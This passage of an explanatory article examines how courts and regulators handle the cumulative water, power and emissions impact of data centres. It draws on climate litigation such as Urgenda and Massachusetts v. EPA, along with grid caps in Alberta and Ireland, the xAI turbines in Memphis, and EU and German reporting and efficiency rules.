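The Californian and Nevadan decisions depended on whether officials had reviewed the whole of one project, and neither established how much water or power several data centres may use together. But a full review in California must cover cumulative effects, and Caltrans, the state's transport department, has kept its *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* online for that purpose since the federal repeal. That review could matter a lot for water in Imperial County, because the developer is also suing the local irrigation district for access to the Colorado River.

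### A drop in the ocean

Cumulative assessment is hard to apply to the climate because the affected resource is the whole atmosphere, everyone on Earth contributes emissions, and any single data centre adds only a tiny share. Governments and companies have therefore argued in court that their own emissions are too small to matter.

In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), several states sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA replied that the states had no right to sue, because regulating American cars would hardly affect the sea-level rise that threatened Massachusetts, and growing emissions from China and India would outweigh any cut. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It said that American transport produced about 6% of the world's CO2, and that cutting those emissions would slow global warming whatever other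 countries did. It added that regulators rarely solve a huge problem in one step. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that the link between new American cars and the loss of a particular coastline was too speculative.

The argument that a contribution is too small to matter came up again in February 2026, when the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. That finding had been the legal basis for limits on greenhouse gas emissions from cars. The agency argued mainly that it had no authority to set those limits, but also that ending all emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the climate by 2100. States and environmental groups challenged the decision in court.

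In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court rejected the argument that a country's emissions can be too small to matter. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, had sued the Dutch government for cutting emissions too slowly. The government argued that the Netherlands caused only about 0.5% of world emissions. The court held that every country has to do its part, and that "no reduction is negligible" because each one leaves more of the world's carbon budget. It ordered the government to cut emissions to 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

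The Netherlands then emitted about 180 million tonnes of CO2e a year, close to what the world's data centres emit now. If 180 million tonnes was too much for a court to ignore, the data-centre industry can't call its own emissions negligible. The comparison doesn't extend to chatbot users, since prompts from a billion light users would emit only about 110,000 tonnes a year. The Dutch court also imposed the duty on a government, which can change what millions of people and companies do.

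Companies have had more success with a related argument, that someone else would emit the same amount. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those from the fuel it sells, by 45% by 2030. An appeals court overturned the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found no basis for setting a particular percentage for one company. It also said that if Shell stopped selling some fuels, other companies would sell them instead. An AI company could make the same argument about data centres, and it would be reasonable while chips are scarce, because a rival would probably buy any chips the company gave up. A government can't make this argument as easily, because its rules bind all the companies in its territory.

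In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the highest court of the United Nations, unanimously advised that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. It said that a state doesn't escape responsibility just because many others contributed, and that scientists can estimate how much each has emitted. Emitting greenhouse gases isn't unlawful in itself, but a state acts unlawfully if it fails to take the care its duties require. The opinion isn't binding and doesn't set emissions limits for individual countries, so it doesn't settle how many gas-powered data centres a government may approve.

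### Why local limits bind first

Because data centres cluster, a local grid can run out of room long before the world does. Alberta is an extreme case. If the 16 GW of connections that developers requested there ran at full power all year, they would use:

> 16 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 140 TWh

The 16 GW that developers wanted to connect in Alberta would be only 0.5% of the world's electricity, but it exceeds the province's peak demand. In June 2025 Alberta's grid operator limited new large connections to a total of 1.2 GW until 2028, less than a tenth of what developers wanted.

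The limit is in gigawatts because a grid has to meet demand even at its yearly peak, such as on a cold winter evening. A data centre that uses a modest amount of electricity over the year can still cause a shortage at that peak, while one that can switch off for a few hours may need no new power station. Annual totals in terawatt-hours don't show this difference.

Ireland has tried to deal with both peak demand and emissions. Its grid operator had in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin, and in December 2025 the energy regulator set conditions for connecting them again. A new data centre must provide generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can supply as much power as it requests from the grid. This protects other customers from shortages. The data centre must also match 80% of its annual electricity use with new renewable generation in Ireland, after a transition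 of up to six years. This limits the growth in emissions, but because the matching is annual, gas plants may still supply the data centre on a calm night.

Local rules can move the harm elsewhere. A developer who can't get a grid connection may install gas turbines, which relieves the grid but adds CO2 and air pollution. In Memphis, xAI's turbines stand in a part of the city that already had an oil refinery, a steel mill and a gas power station. American law requires the strictest review, which models a plant's pollution together with that of nearby sources, only for "major" sources. The threshold for this kind of plant is normally 250 tons a year, so the county's cap of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides kept the site well below it. The cap probably prevents a lot of pollution, but residents can't tell from it whether the air is safe once other sources are included. xAI has also installed turbines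 just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different regulator issues the permits, although the pollution can cross the border.

The Netherlands has enforced a local limit much more strictly. EU law protects certain habitats from projects that would damage them, alone or in combination with others, and many Dutch nature reserves already receive more nitrogen than their plants can tolerate. In 2019 the country's highest administrative court struck down a scheme that let small new sources of nitrogen go ahead on the promise of future cuts, and about 18,000 building projects stalled. In 2022 the court also rejected an exemption for construction work, in a case about a carbon-storage project called Porthos. A year later it let Porthos proceed because an individual assessment showed that the project's small, temporary emissions would do no harm.

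The Dutch rules counted small contributions of nitrogen, but much of the burden fell on new projects, even though farming was the largest domestic source. The same could happen with data centres. Once an area reaches its limit, officials may reject an efficient new site while an inefficient old one nearby continues to use a third of its electricity for cooling.

### Reporting totals, and limiting them

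Officials can't add up effects that nobody reports. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment have to report their energy and water use to a European database every year. They also report waste heat, renewable energy and power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. The public sees only national and EU totals, because each site's figures are confidential. National totals help governments plan their grids, but they don't show residents how much water a nearby data centre uses.

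The AI Act requires information on models instead of buildings. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers document the energy used in training, but only a benchmark of the computing needed to answer requests. Even a regulator with access to both the database and the model documents couldn't work out how much electricity AI uses in Europe, because the database doesn't separate AI from other computing and the documents don't record AI's total electricity use.

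Most limits on data centres have applied to intensity, the amount of energy or pollution per unit of output. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2. Such a rule cuts waste but doesn't cap total electricity use. A site with 50 MW of computers and a PUE of 1.5 draws 75 MW. If it expands to 200 MW of computers and improves its PUE to 1.1, it draws 220 MW, nearly three times as much. The table shows what each of several rules leaves uncapped.

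| Rule | What it limits | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| German efficiency law | Overhead per unit of computing | The number and size of data centres |
| Irish connection rules | Reliance on the grid and on existing power stations | Total electricity use |
| Alberta's temporary cap | New gigawatts on the grid | Data centres with their own power stations |
| Memphis permit | Nitrogen oxides from one site | Pollution from other sites |

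Some critics want a limit on the industry's total demand. Wiesner and colleagues argue that efficiency won't restrain AI's energy use and that governments should set explicit limits. In December 2025, more than 200 American environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres. Supporters say a pause would give regulators time to write rules before companies build gas plants that will run for decades. The argument is reasonable where construction is outpacing planning, as in Texas.

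The main objection is that companies will build elsewhere. In 2019, when data centres used about 7% of its electricity, Singapore stopped approving new ones. It reopened applications in 2022 with a small quota. Developers built a large cluster across the border in Johor, Malaysia, where coal supplies much more of the electricity. Cheap land would have attracted some of them anyway, but the pause may have raised world emissions even though it relieved Singapore's grid.

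A limit on one industry's electricity can also stop the wrong projects. It would treat a hospital's records and a video generator alike, and it would favour companies that already have capacity, since newcomers couldn't compete with them. A limit in terawatt-hours is also a poor measure of climate impact, because it counts gas and wind power equally. An economy-wide cap on emissions would avoid that problem, but it wouldn't protect the aquifer in the earlier example, which needs a limit in cubic metres of water.
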